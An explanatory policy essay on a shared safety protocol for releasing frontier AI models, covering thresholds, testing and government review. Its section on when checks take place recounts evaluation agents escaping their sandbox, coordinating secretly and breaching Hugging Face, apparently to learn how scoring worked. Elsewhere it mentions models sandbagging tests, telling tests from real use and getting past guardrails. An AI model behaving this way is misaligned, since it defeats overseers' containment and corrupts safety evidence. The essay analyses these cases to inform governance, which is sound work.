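# Designing a shared safety protocol for releasing frontier AI models

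## What a release protocol is and why developers would share one

A release protocol is a set of rules for whether and how a company makes a new AI model available to people outside the company. The rules cover what the company must test, which protections it needs, who must approve the launch and what happens afterwards. They apply to frontier developers, the companies that train general-purpose models at or near the highest capability reached so far. The rules are meant to prevent catastrophe, meaning mass casualties, very large economic damage or a lasting loss of human control over AI systems. The leading developers each have such rules for their own models, and a shared protocol would bind several competitors to the same rules.

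### One release decision

When a developer has trained a model and wants customers to have it, someone must decide whether to release it. Release can mean putting the model in a product, opening an interface that programmers can call, or publishing the weights, the numbers that make up the model.

Before a release, testers check whether the model can do certain dangerous things, such as coaching a person with an undergraduate science degree through making a biological weapon. They use careful prompts, added tools and sometimes further training to draw out abilities that a casual test would miss but a determined user would find. This process is called elicitation. The developer has already set a capability threshold, the level of ability at which stronger safeguards become mandatory. These can include training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring how people use it, limiting who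 gets access and guarding the weights against theft. Some danger, called the residual risk, will remain even with safeguards, and a person or committee must judge whether it is small enough to launch the model as planned, or at all.

An if-then commitment is a promise that if a model reaches a given threshold, the developer will take a given action. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) uses the example of a model that could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons, and so greatly increase the number of people able to make and use them. When the paper appeared, even the best models probably lacked this ability. If-then commitments appeal to drafters partly because the parties need not agree on when such a model will arrive. A developer that thinks the danger is remote can still sign, since most of the burden comes only when a model meets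 the condition. But the promise is of little use unless tests can detect when a model reaches the threshold and the developer knows how to carry out the promised action.

An OpenAI model met a condition of this kind in September 2026. The company announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra, if suitably equipped, could find new security holes in many well-defended systems and develop attacks on them without step-by-step human direction. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the level that the company's rules label Critical, and OpenAI released it with stronger safeguards. OpenAI held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026).

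That second document also divides a model's life into three stages: research in sealed-off environments, internal deployment (practical use by OpenAI's own staff), and external deployment. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. The earlier reviews matter because a model can do damage before any customer has seen it. OpenAI sets the thresholds and makes the decision at every review.

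### From the first policies to Seoul

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of such company policies in 2023. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first that September and called it the Responsible Scaling Policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk below acceptable levels. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework followed. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), these were the three detailed policies that existed when a much larger group of companies made a joint promise at the AI summit in Seoul.

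The British and South Korean governments announced that promise, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, on 21 May 2024. The sixteen first signatories included Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, along with Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung of South Korea, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu of China. Each agreed to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in France. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the full text, which has eight numbered commitments. Two of them matter most for drafting a release protocol.

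Under Commitment II, signatories must set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. They must explain how they chose these thresholds, give concrete examples and monitor how close their models are to them. Under Commitment IV, they must have a process for continuing to develop and deploy a model only if they assess that residual risk would stay below the thresholds. If no mitigation can achieve this, they promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

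That is a strong commitment, but each signatory defines its own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" and from its home government "as appropriate", and judges for itself whether residual risk falls below them. A company may change its approach over time if it explains why in public. It may also withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit for society. Nothing in the text ties one company's thresholds to another's. At the same summit, 27 nations agreed to work on shared risk thresholds for frontier AI, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. That agreement was between states, and it left the numbers and definitions for later.

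Four more companies joined after Seoul, bringing the total to twenty. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve that had published a framework by December 2025. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, named six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Of the remaining two, IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework only for AI that runs on devices.

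### The common skeleton

The twelve frameworks follow roughly the same order: threshold, test, safeguard, decision, disclosure. METR breaks this sequence into nine elements and counts how many of the twelve policies contain each one. It did so in the March 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and again in December 2025.

| Step | METR's element | March 2025 | December 2025 |
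|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Capability thresholds | 9 | 9 |
| Test | Eliciting the model's full capability | 7 | 7 |
| Test | Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 | 9 |
| Safeguard | Security of the model weights | 11 | 11 |
| Safeguard | Protections on the deployed model | 11 | 12 |
| Decision | Conditions for halting deployment | 8 | 9 |
| Decision | Conditions for halting development | 7 | 8 |
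| Disclosure | Accountability, internal and external | 10 | 12 |
| Disclosure | Updating the policy | 12 | 12 |

Disclosure is the least exact match, because METR's accountability element is mainly about oversight by boards and third parties, and publication is only part of that.

The counts record whether an element is present but give little indication of how strong it is. For example, four quite different policies count equally among the nine with conditions for halting deployment. Microsoft commits to pausing both development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate. Meta's rule for a model at its "high" risk level is "Do not release". At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates makes the final decision on the advice of an internal safety group, and may accept residual risk. xAI's conditions consist of two test scores. Its model must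 answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry, and must be dishonest less than half the time on a benchmark called MASK.

Thresholds vary in the same way, even for a single danger. For biological weapons, OpenAI asks whether a model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, measured against the tools available in 2021. Anthropic, in version 2.2 of its policy, asked whether the model could significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain and deploy such weapons. Google DeepMind looks for additional expected harm "at severe scale" from actors with low to medium resources. The same model could plausibly cross one of these thresholds and not another, and without a common test nobody could tell whether the difference lay in the model or in the wording. Magic and xAI also set capability thresholds, but METR found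 no stated intention in either policy to bring out a model's full capability in testing (see the elicitation row), so a result below the threshold may reflect a weak test.

Most of the decision clauses also depend on an adjective such as "adequate", "appropriate" or "acceptable", and METR observed in March 2025 that there was no consensus or clear framework for determining an acceptable level of risk. A developer can show partial protection, meaning that safeguards lower residual risk, by comparing a model with and without them. Showing sufficient protection requires a stated tolerable level of risk and evidence that the model's residual risk stays below it.

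### What sharing would add

Suppose the developer has a rival that finishes a comparable model in the same month. The developer finds that its own model has crossed the threshold and holds it back for eight weeks while it builds better monitoring. The rival has worded its threshold differently, so its model passes and launches on schedule. Customers move to the rival, and so does anyone looking for dangerous help. The delay has lost the first company customers and done very little to protect the public.

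Under a common protocol, the same test result would trigger the same action at both companies. Outsiders could also compare the two against one standard, which they cannot do with twelve separately worded policies. Respondents to the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) leaned toward this approach, generally agreeing that companies or governments alone should not set thresholds and that external actors should be able to verify them. These are opinions about good design, and they leave open whether rivals would accept thresholds set this way.

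Sharing a protocol would also change who can rewrite the rules. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, five of them from 2026. OpenAI began rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, after its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Such revisions can be improvements, and OpenAI's responded to a real failure, but a company acting alone can loosen its rules just as easily, and its rivals have no say. If changes needed the other members' consent, each developer could rely on the others' restraint. This matters because safeguards cost money. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the compute overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%, which is easier to bear if competitors bear it too.

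The separate policies already depend partly on what rivals do. Google DeepMind's framework allows the company to treat its security as adequate if it matches or exceeds what others apply to models with similar capabilities, so its standard may move with theirs. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) opens with a chapter of recommendations for the whole industry and includes an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Grande (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* that the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI separately called for tighter rules on 30 November 2026 and pointed to their own voluntary pauses. A company that has just paused has an obvious commercial interest in seeing its rivals pause too. That interest doesn't make the argument for tighter rules wrong, and it may persuade companies to sign a shared protocol.

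Developers have reasons to refuse. A shared protocol takes longer to amend than a company's own, which is a serious drawback when models change within months. It may also require only what the least willing member will accept, and it would suit some companies badly. Cohere's framework, for instance, is about risks to its business customers, such as insecure code and illegal discrimination. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards outright. According to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), Meta's position is that each company should take responsibility for the safety of its own products. Agreement among rivals also doesn't guarantee sufficient protection, since a whole industry can share the wrong threshold.

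### Where things stood in early December 2026

The frontier developers had no binding release protocol in common. Each worked under its own framework, and existing laws and official codes largely built on that arrangement. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, and the European Union's Code of Practice commits signatories to proceed only if they determine that systemic risks are acceptable. Under both, developers set most of the thresholds themselves. Australia announced on 10 November that it would legislate mandatory protections, but Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) noted that there was no draft bill and no definition of the models covered. The same month, six countries and ten companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, backed a "Paris call" that includes some independent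 testing. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reported that Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not signed, and that it was unclear how anyone would enforce it. On 3 December, the companies that had signed a voluntary White House accord were still setting dates for its first controls, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a standards body that they hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026).

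## Choosing the harms, models and moments the protocol covers

Before anyone can test a model, the drafters have to agree which harms the protocol covers, how capable a model must be before stronger safeguards become mandatory, and when to check it. The companies' own frameworks differ on all three. A gap in the scope does more damage than a weak clause elsewhere, because none of the other rules apply to a model outside the scope.

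### Four harms

The harms usually proposed for coverage are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, loss of human control over AI systems, and automated AI research. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed mandatory outside testing for much the same list of harms. He would let the government block a release on any of these grounds but no others, and he compares the arrangement to aviation regulation.

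Existing frameworks support some of the four more than others. In METR's December 2025 list, eleven of the twelve covered biological or chemical weapons, ten covered cyberattack and six covered automated AI research. Only Google DeepMind, Naver and xAI named loss of control or misalignment outright. (Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.)

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains five criteria that could help drafters choose which harms to cover. The capability must have a plausible path to severe harm, and testers must be able to measure it. The harm must be severe, new compared with what people could do with 2021 tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Measurability matters most in a shared document, because each member will interpret an unmeasurable trigger for itself.

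Severity needs a common definition too. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and gives existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples. A cyberattack that cost $300 billion and killed nobody would meet OpenAI's definition but might not meet Anthropic's. Definitions can differ even within one company. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for legal compliance, says that the company's Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently.

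Biological and chemical weapons are the easiest trigger to agree on, because the potential harm is plain and nearly every framework already covers it. Companies have also acted on it. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to build such weapons. Written tests only partly measure the danger, since a user can receive a correct explanation and still fail in the laboratory. Drafters must also decide whether to include radiological and nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind and Microsoft include them, OpenAI only studies them for now, and Anthropic has dropped them from its current threshold.

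Cyberattack is easier to test, since the whole task takes place on computers. There is real misuse to point to as well: Bengio and colleagues cited company analyses in which criminals and state-associated groups used AI tools in their operations. But the skill that finds a hole for an attacker also finds it for the defender who wants to close it, and a low threshold would restrict useful security products. Anthropic's current table of thresholds has no row for cyberattack, although Amodei wants mandatory testing for it. A further argument for including it comes from OpenAI, which warned in April 2025 that a model able to get past sandboxing or monitoring could undermine the company's ability to track every other risk. (A sandbox is a sealed-off computing environment.)

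Loss of control could be the worst of the four harms and is the hardest to turn into a trigger. The risk depends as much on what a model tends to do as on what it can do, and Bengio and colleagues found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. OpenAI therefore keeps several related dangers, including self-replication and deliberate underperformance on tests, in a category for further research. Anthropic's threshold depends partly on how a model is used. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for independent action and subterfuge. The same model could meet the threshold at a company that lets it edit training code but not at one that doesn't. A shared protocol could tie its trigger to access, which is easier to check than a model's aims. For example, it could require stronger safeguards whenever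 a model can change training code or safety evidence without a person's approval.

Automated AI research belongs on the list because it could bring the other three dangers forward. Anthropic argues that it could, by itself, speed up progress so much that all the other threats develop very quickly. But the harm is indirect, the evidence is productivity data that rivals guard closely, and the companies are trying to build the capability. Meta's framework leaves automated AI research out. It would also be a weak trigger for a release gate, because most of its effect occurs inside the company.

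The EU's Code of Practice adds a fifth candidate by requiring signatories to assess harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour across large populations or among important decision-makers. OpenAI (2026) listed it among the risks that the Frontier Governance Framework covers. A shared protocol can reasonably leave manipulation to the law for now, because it is hard to tie to a single, measurable catastrophic event.

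### Which models, and how capable

Amodei would require testing for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers know that limit in advance, so the rule is hard to dispute, but computing power is a poor guide to danger. Bengio and colleagues found that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training, including letting a model compute for longer before it answers. A small model with good later training could therefore stay under the limit and still be dangerous. A protocol can use computing power to decide who must test, add any model that matches a covered one on agreed tests, and use the capability thresholds to decide which safeguards apply.

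The frameworks differ most in those thresholds. The table compares the level at which each of four developers begins to require stronger protections against biological misuse, or the nearest equivalent. The Anthropic wording dates from July 2026 and the OpenAI wording from April 2025. The other two are worded as METR quoted them in December 2025.

| Developer | Whom the model helps | What it helps them do | Compared with |
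|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree | "create/obtain and deploy" weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages" | No baseline stated |
| OpenAI | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | "create known biological or chemical threats" | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 |
| Google DeepMind | Actors with low to medium resources | Cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" | A world without generative AI |
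| Meta | Small cells with low or moderate skill | Succeed at complex chemical and biological workflows | Whether frontier AI would "uniquely enable" the attack |

Suppose a model helps a science graduate make a known agent but gives no useful help with deploying it. OpenAI's threshold refers only to creating the threat, so an honest assessor there would classify the model as High. Anthropic's threshold also requires that the user be able to deploy the weapon, with the potential for catastrophic damage, so an equally honest assessor there could place the model below it.

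Whether help counts also depends on who receives it. Help for a trained virologist with no money, who has high skill but low resources, could count at Google DeepMind but would not count under the other three descriptions. The baseline also matters when a rival's model already gives the same help. OpenAI would still count the help, because its baseline is 2021, when no such model existed. Anthropic states no baseline for this threshold, so its assessor could reasonably count only what the new model adds.

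OpenAI's phrase "meaningful counterfactual assistance" is a good candidate for rewriting, since two people can agree on every test result and still disagree about "meaningful". A shared version might read:

> People with an undergraduate science degree and no specialist laboratory training attempt an agreed set of harmless stand-in tasks using the model with its refusal training removed. A matched group attempts the same tasks using the internet and no AI model. The model crosses the threshold unless the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the first group's success rate to the second's lies entirely below two.

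If 18 of 100 people succeed with the model and 10 of 100 succeed without it, the ratio is 1.8. One developer might report that the model fell short of a doubling. But the 90% interval for groups of this size runs from about 1.0 to 3.3, which includes a doubling, so the model crosses the threshold under this clause. The clause's last sentence settles who bears the burden of doubt, which the existing wording leaves open. OpenAI took the same approach in August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra.

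The doubling and the 90% are examples. Members would have to argue about both and decide whether the stand-in tasks include deployment. The advantage is that they would do this once, before a particular model and its launch date were at stake.

A measurable threshold is easier to write for cyberattacks. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) sets one where a model solves, half the time, offensive challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Two laboratories using the same challenges should get similar results. But the threshold could still be too high or too low, and METR does not claim that the example reduces risk to an acceptable level.

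Anthropic doubts that such detail is possible yet. It says in its policy that it cannot specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, so it asks developers for a strong argument instead. It also acknowledges the drawback that one company's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. This flexibility works better for a company judging its own models than for a contract between rivals.

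Precise wording is also not enough if each company writes its own. Anthropic clarified its threshold for automated AI research in April 2026 after readers found the language unclear. The threshold now covers a doubling in the rate of progress. In the company's example, computing power and better algorithms normally make training nine times more effective in a year, so a doubled rate would make it about 81 times more effective, because a year would contain two years' progress. Anthropic compares the new rate with both the rate it would expect and the fastest it has seen over at least three model generations without significant AI help. OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement includes a fivefold speed-up over 2024, sustained for several months. A developer whose progress tripled because of AI would cross Anthropic's threshold but not meet OpenAI's speed criterion.

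### Risk tolerances stated as probabilities

A risk tolerance is a limit on how likely a given harm may be over a given period. Older industries express such limits as numbers. Under American aviation guidance, a failure that would destroy an aircraft is acceptable only if its probability is on the order of one in a billion per flight hour. In a fleet that flies 10 million hours a year, each such failure would be expected to cause one accident per century. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has used a benchmark of one in 10,000 per reactor per year for severe core damage, or about one event per century across 100 reactors.

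The same approach for an AI model would require an estimate of how many people might attempt an attack and how much the model would improve their chances. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten groups a year try to make a weapon, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success without the model and a 1 in 1,000 chance with it. The yearly probability of a successful attack rises from about 0.1% to about 1%, an increase of 0.9 percentage points. If the members tolerate an increase of 0.1 points, the developer cannot release the model without safeguards. Safeguards that remove nine-tenths of the added risk reduce it to 0.09 points, just within the tolerance. But nobody knows how many groups would try, and if the number were thirty, the same safeguards would leave 0.27 points of added risk, too much to allow the release.

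In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) recommended that a company first state how much risk it will tolerate, use that risk threshold to set its capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds for individual decisions. They considered risk thresholds more principled but harder to evaluate reliably.

That difficulty largely explains why developers still prefer capability thresholds. Testers can measure what a model does now, but the probability of a catastrophe also depends on attackers who adapt and on events with almost no historical record. Aircraft engineers, by contrast, can draw on failure rates for parts that have flown for decades. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, found no stable scientific consensus and noted that most AI risk standards predate frontier models.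 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* compares AI with aviation and nuclear power, and attributes the difficulty of matching their rigour to the complexity that emerges at each new level of capability. If so, a jump in capability could make a risk estimate obsolete just when a developer needs it. Companies may also prefer capability thresholds because a published figure for acceptable deaths could be used against them in court.

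Capability thresholds don't specify how much risk is tolerable. A shared protocol could at least require members to publish the level of risk they would accept and their risk estimate with its assumptions, even if capability thresholds still decide whether a model is released. Outsiders could then see that a release depended on assuming ten attackers rather than thirty.

### When the checks take place

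A protocol with its only gate at release would not have prevented the most serious known incident of 2026. OpenAI was evaluating the cyber skills of a large group of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) when the agents escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents were likely responsible.

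METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) reconstructs how the agents behaved. About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. METR judged that the main purpose seemed to be learning how the evaluation's scoring worked, not stealing the answers. According to Tarre's *OpenAI says Astra may hit critical cyber threshold* (2026), OpenAI said that Astra was not involved.

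The breach came from a test and involved no customer or launch. The usual approach is to set a threshold, test the model against it, and add safeguards after a worrying result, but those safeguards would also have come too late. One remedy is to assume that every new model has reached the next threshold until tests show that it hasn't, and to run those tests with the safeguards that threshold requires.

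However, the incident may have been an ordinary engineering failure, in which a sandbox leaked, nobody was watching closely enough, and software working on a task got out through the gap. The remedy would then be better security and monitoring, with no need for a new approval before internal use. Later evidence gives this view some support. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* described how OpenAI replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the point where the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. In September, another model reached the live internet through a configuration error during training. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The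 September case is better evidence because the replay tested the system on an incident OpenAI had already studied.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sees the incident very differently. In a lawsuit against OpenAI, he called it one of 80 that showed a "loss of control" and blamed a culture that put growth ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI can contest these allegations in court. The engineering explanation accounts for how the agents got out, but less well for why hundreds of them coordinated through an unauthorised channel to attack an outside company. A drafter does not have to settle the dispute, because poor containment and poor control are both reasons to check a model and its surroundings before staff put it to work. OpenAI drew a similar lesson and now combines sandboxing with monitoring across most of its internal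 and external use. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the incident as a reason to strengthen safeguards at every stage of training, and training pauses followed.

Internal deployment is also worth covering because staff tools often have fewer restrictions than the public product, and a thief can steal weights that the company has never released. Anthropic expects the danger of sabotage by AI to appear first inside major AI companies, where a model could influence how its successors are trained and the evidence people use to judge whether those successors are safe. That evidence may already be unreliable by the time of release.

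Current rules only partly address this concern. Anthropic promises to publish a risk analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than those it has already analysed. This informs the public, but it can come after the model is in use. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment of a model with High cyber ability. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, notes that cyber is the only category that triggers this requirement. A model that was dangerous in some other way could therefore be widely used internally without these safeguards.

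Developers reasonably object that they need to use a model to find its faults and build its safeguards, so slow approval for every experiment would delay safety work along with everything else. Internal use also expands gradually, so there is no launch date to which a rule could apply. METR's example framework handles this with short checks before new teams get access, before the model gets new tools, and before it runs significant internal operations. A small group could then study a model in containment while wider use waits for a review.

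Checks can begin even earlier. Under EU guidelines, a model's life starts with its large pre-training run, the long first phase of training. Nothing can be tested at that point, so a protocol can require only a forecast of the model's abilities, security for the weights and a testing plan. METR's example then calls for a light evaluation each time the model's effective computing power doubles, meaning raw computing power adjusted for better algorithms. A tenfold increase would trigger three of these checks, giving the developer some chance of noticing a capability jump before training ends. OpenAI now argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a later phase that rewards a model for successful behaviour.

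Release calls for the full assessment. Publishing the weights deserves a separate review, even if the same model has been available through a controlled interface for months. Once the weights are public, the developer can't monitor use, withdraw access or stop others from removing the model's refusals. Publication can also weaken other members' duties. METR's example lifts the requirement for strong protection of weights if a model is less capable than one already available for download, so a developer that published a strong model would free rivals with weaker models from that duty. Members would therefore have reason to want advance notice of publication.

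The protocol needs to define a major upgrade without relying on the product's name. The EU guidelines count later versions built from the same pre-training run as the same model, so a trigger that applied only to "new models" could miss a large improvement. Anthropic publishes a fresh analysis when a public model is "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed, but the company decides what is significant. METR's example requires a full assessment after any material change in a model's abilities, tendencies or access to tools, and generally at least every six months for the most capable models on the market. A shared protocol could make "material" concrete by setting a minimum gain on the agreed tests and by counting new tools as an upgrade even when the weights stay the same.

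## Testing a model before the decision

Testing usually moves from quick checks to time-consuming ones, so that evaluators spend most of their time on the models that need it. For each step, the protocol should state which results would delay the release, limit its scope or require stronger safeguards. Otherwise a developer can run every test, publish the scores and launch as planned regardless of the results.

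### From screening to outside review

The cheapest step is a set of automated screening tests. In METR's example framework, testers begin with these and move to more intensive work when a score, a pattern of use or a serious incident raises concern. A low score can also exempt a model from some later steps. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, requires no outside evaluation for a given risk if a model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. To qualify, the model must score at most trivially higher on light benchmarks, and the developer must foresee no materially different way for it to cause harm. A clearly higher score would send the model to full testing. Members should set the threshold for full testing low, because a false alarm adds a few weeks of work, while a miss lets a dangerous model skip the tests designed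 to catch it.

Full capability tests use tasks that resemble the dangerous activity, and testers try hard to help the model succeed. The number of attempts affects the score. A model that solves a task on 30% of independent attempts has about an 83% chance of solving it at least once in five tries. The higher figure is more relevant if an attacker can try repeatedly and recognise success. The Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares what eight developers report about their methods, lists five-attempt scores among the results for weapons-related tests. An inconclusive score should count as crossing the capability threshold. The result can differ by area. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company treated its three GPT-5.6 models as High in cyber and in biology and chemistry, but not in AI self-improvement, and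 chose safeguards to match.

Testers then attack those safeguards. The EU code calls for checks on whether the protections work as planned, whether anyone has got round them and how likely they are to become less effective. It requires broader and deeper testing where a release depends more heavily on a safeguard. If testers find a dependable way past a safeguard, the developer should judge the model as if it lacked that safeguard until the developer has fixed the fault and the testers have tried again.

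Serious faults can still surface after launch. In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a possible way around the guardrails of Anthropic's Fable model that drew out information about software vulnerabilities, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). The US government then cut off foreign users. It lifted the controls on Fable in July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

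Tests of conduct examine what a model tends to do when it has a chance to deceive, cheat or exceed its instructions. A model that conceals its actions may need closer monitoring and less access to company systems, even if its abilities fall below every threshold. Bad conduct also makes low scores on the earlier tests less reliable, because the model may have underperformed on purpose. When testers suspect this, METR's example framework calls for further training to see whether the scores rise.

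Evaluators from outside the company then repeat the most important tests and examine the evidence behind the rest. If the model scores higher in their tests than in the developer's, the choice of safeguards should be based on the higher score, provided that the evaluators have checked it for errors. The EU code requires outside evaluators who don't depend on the developer financially. It makes an exception if the developer searches early and finds nobody qualified, but the developer must then count the missing review as added uncertainty. A shared protocol could be stricter and allow only a limited release until an outside evaluator has done the review.

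### Four terms every member must share

Two developers could follow all these steps and still produce results that nobody can compare. The protocol therefore has to specify which version of the model evaluators test, how hard they try, how long they have and who sees the results.

The version customers receive is usually the wrong one for a capability test, because it may refuse the task. A refusal shows that the safeguard worked once, but little about what someone could do after removing it. The EU code therefore gives evaluators access, where appropriate, to the version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators also need the final version to test its safeguards. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, METR (2026) received both the final model and a version without guardrails, along with access to the model's raw written reasoning. A protocol must also account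 for training that continues after testing starts, since evaluators may otherwise approve a version that is never released to customers.

Effort is harder to define. The EU code's minimum is that testers match the skill of the people likely to misuse the model and the tools customers are likely to give it, so companies that imagine different attackers will make different efforts. METR's example framework suggests more concrete measures, including whether the developer has spent at least one person's full working week drawing out the model's ability on complex tasks. Another is to let an AI agent keep working until its performance levels off or the computing bill reaches what a skilled person would charge for the same job. Members could adopt both as minimums and require each developer to hand over its best prompts and tools, so that outsiders don't spend their limited time rediscovering them.

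The EU code treats 20 business days of testing as appropriate for most risks and methods. This is a substantial delay at the current pace of releases. OpenAI published its GPT-5.6 system card on 9 July 2026 and released Astra in September, so four weeks would take up roughly half the time between them. Developers could shorten the delay by giving evaluators an almost finished model early, then asking them to check what changed in the final version. But requiring outside review achieves little if evaluators have only a few days, because they need time to debug their own tests before they can trust a low score.

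The terms for publishing an evaluation also matter. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR considered it reasonable for a developer to check for secrets, and reported that the review did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the work as formal oversight. Under METR's example framework, a developer generally could not delay publication for more than 30 business days after learning of the findings. The details of a working attack should go only to people who can fix the fault.

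A shared clause on these four points might read:

> At least 20 business days before the release decision, the developer gives the outside evaluators the final model, a version without refusal training, the model's raw reasoning, and the developer's own results, prompts and tools. If later training raises any agreed test score by more than the agreed margin, the period starts again. The evaluators send their conclusions to the people making the release decision and may publish them. The developer may remove trade secrets and details that would help an attacker, but may not change or block a conclusion.

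The clause would also need a rule on how developers handle test data. The EU code bars a developer from storing or analysing outside evaluators' inputs to a model, or the model's outputs, without the evaluators' permission. This helps keep the test questions out of the next model's training data.

### Testing by governments

Obvious candidates for outside evaluator include the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the UK's AI Security Institute. Government evaluators can use classified knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks that private evaluators lack, and their scientists don't depend on a developer for their next contract. However, a government can also restrict access for reasons that have little to do with the quality of the tests.

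In May 2026, the US agency NIST announced a multi-agency task force to evaluate leading models before the public could use them, according to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*. An executive order on 2 June provided for a government review of up to 30 days before release. Developers' participation was formally voluntary, but the law firm HSF Kramer (2026) doubted that it was voluntary in practice, because the review was backed by the threat of immediate export controls. The Journal reported in July that officials had not finished developing the framework. In September, groups from the left and the right asked the administration to publish it, which the administration had declined to do, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). Without published criteria, rivals can't tell what an American approval covers, so a shared protocol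 shouldn't accept one in place of its own tests.

The UK institute receives models before release under voluntary agreements with the main developers. It evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos in April 2026 and found that the model could exploit security weaknesses. The result led other countries to ask what they could learn from the institute's work, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

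Five months later, the institute lost access to the next version. It said in a letter that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. In late September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that both companies would hold back new models. The cause was apparently the Trump administration, which had told the two companies to withhold their models until American authorities judged them secure, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

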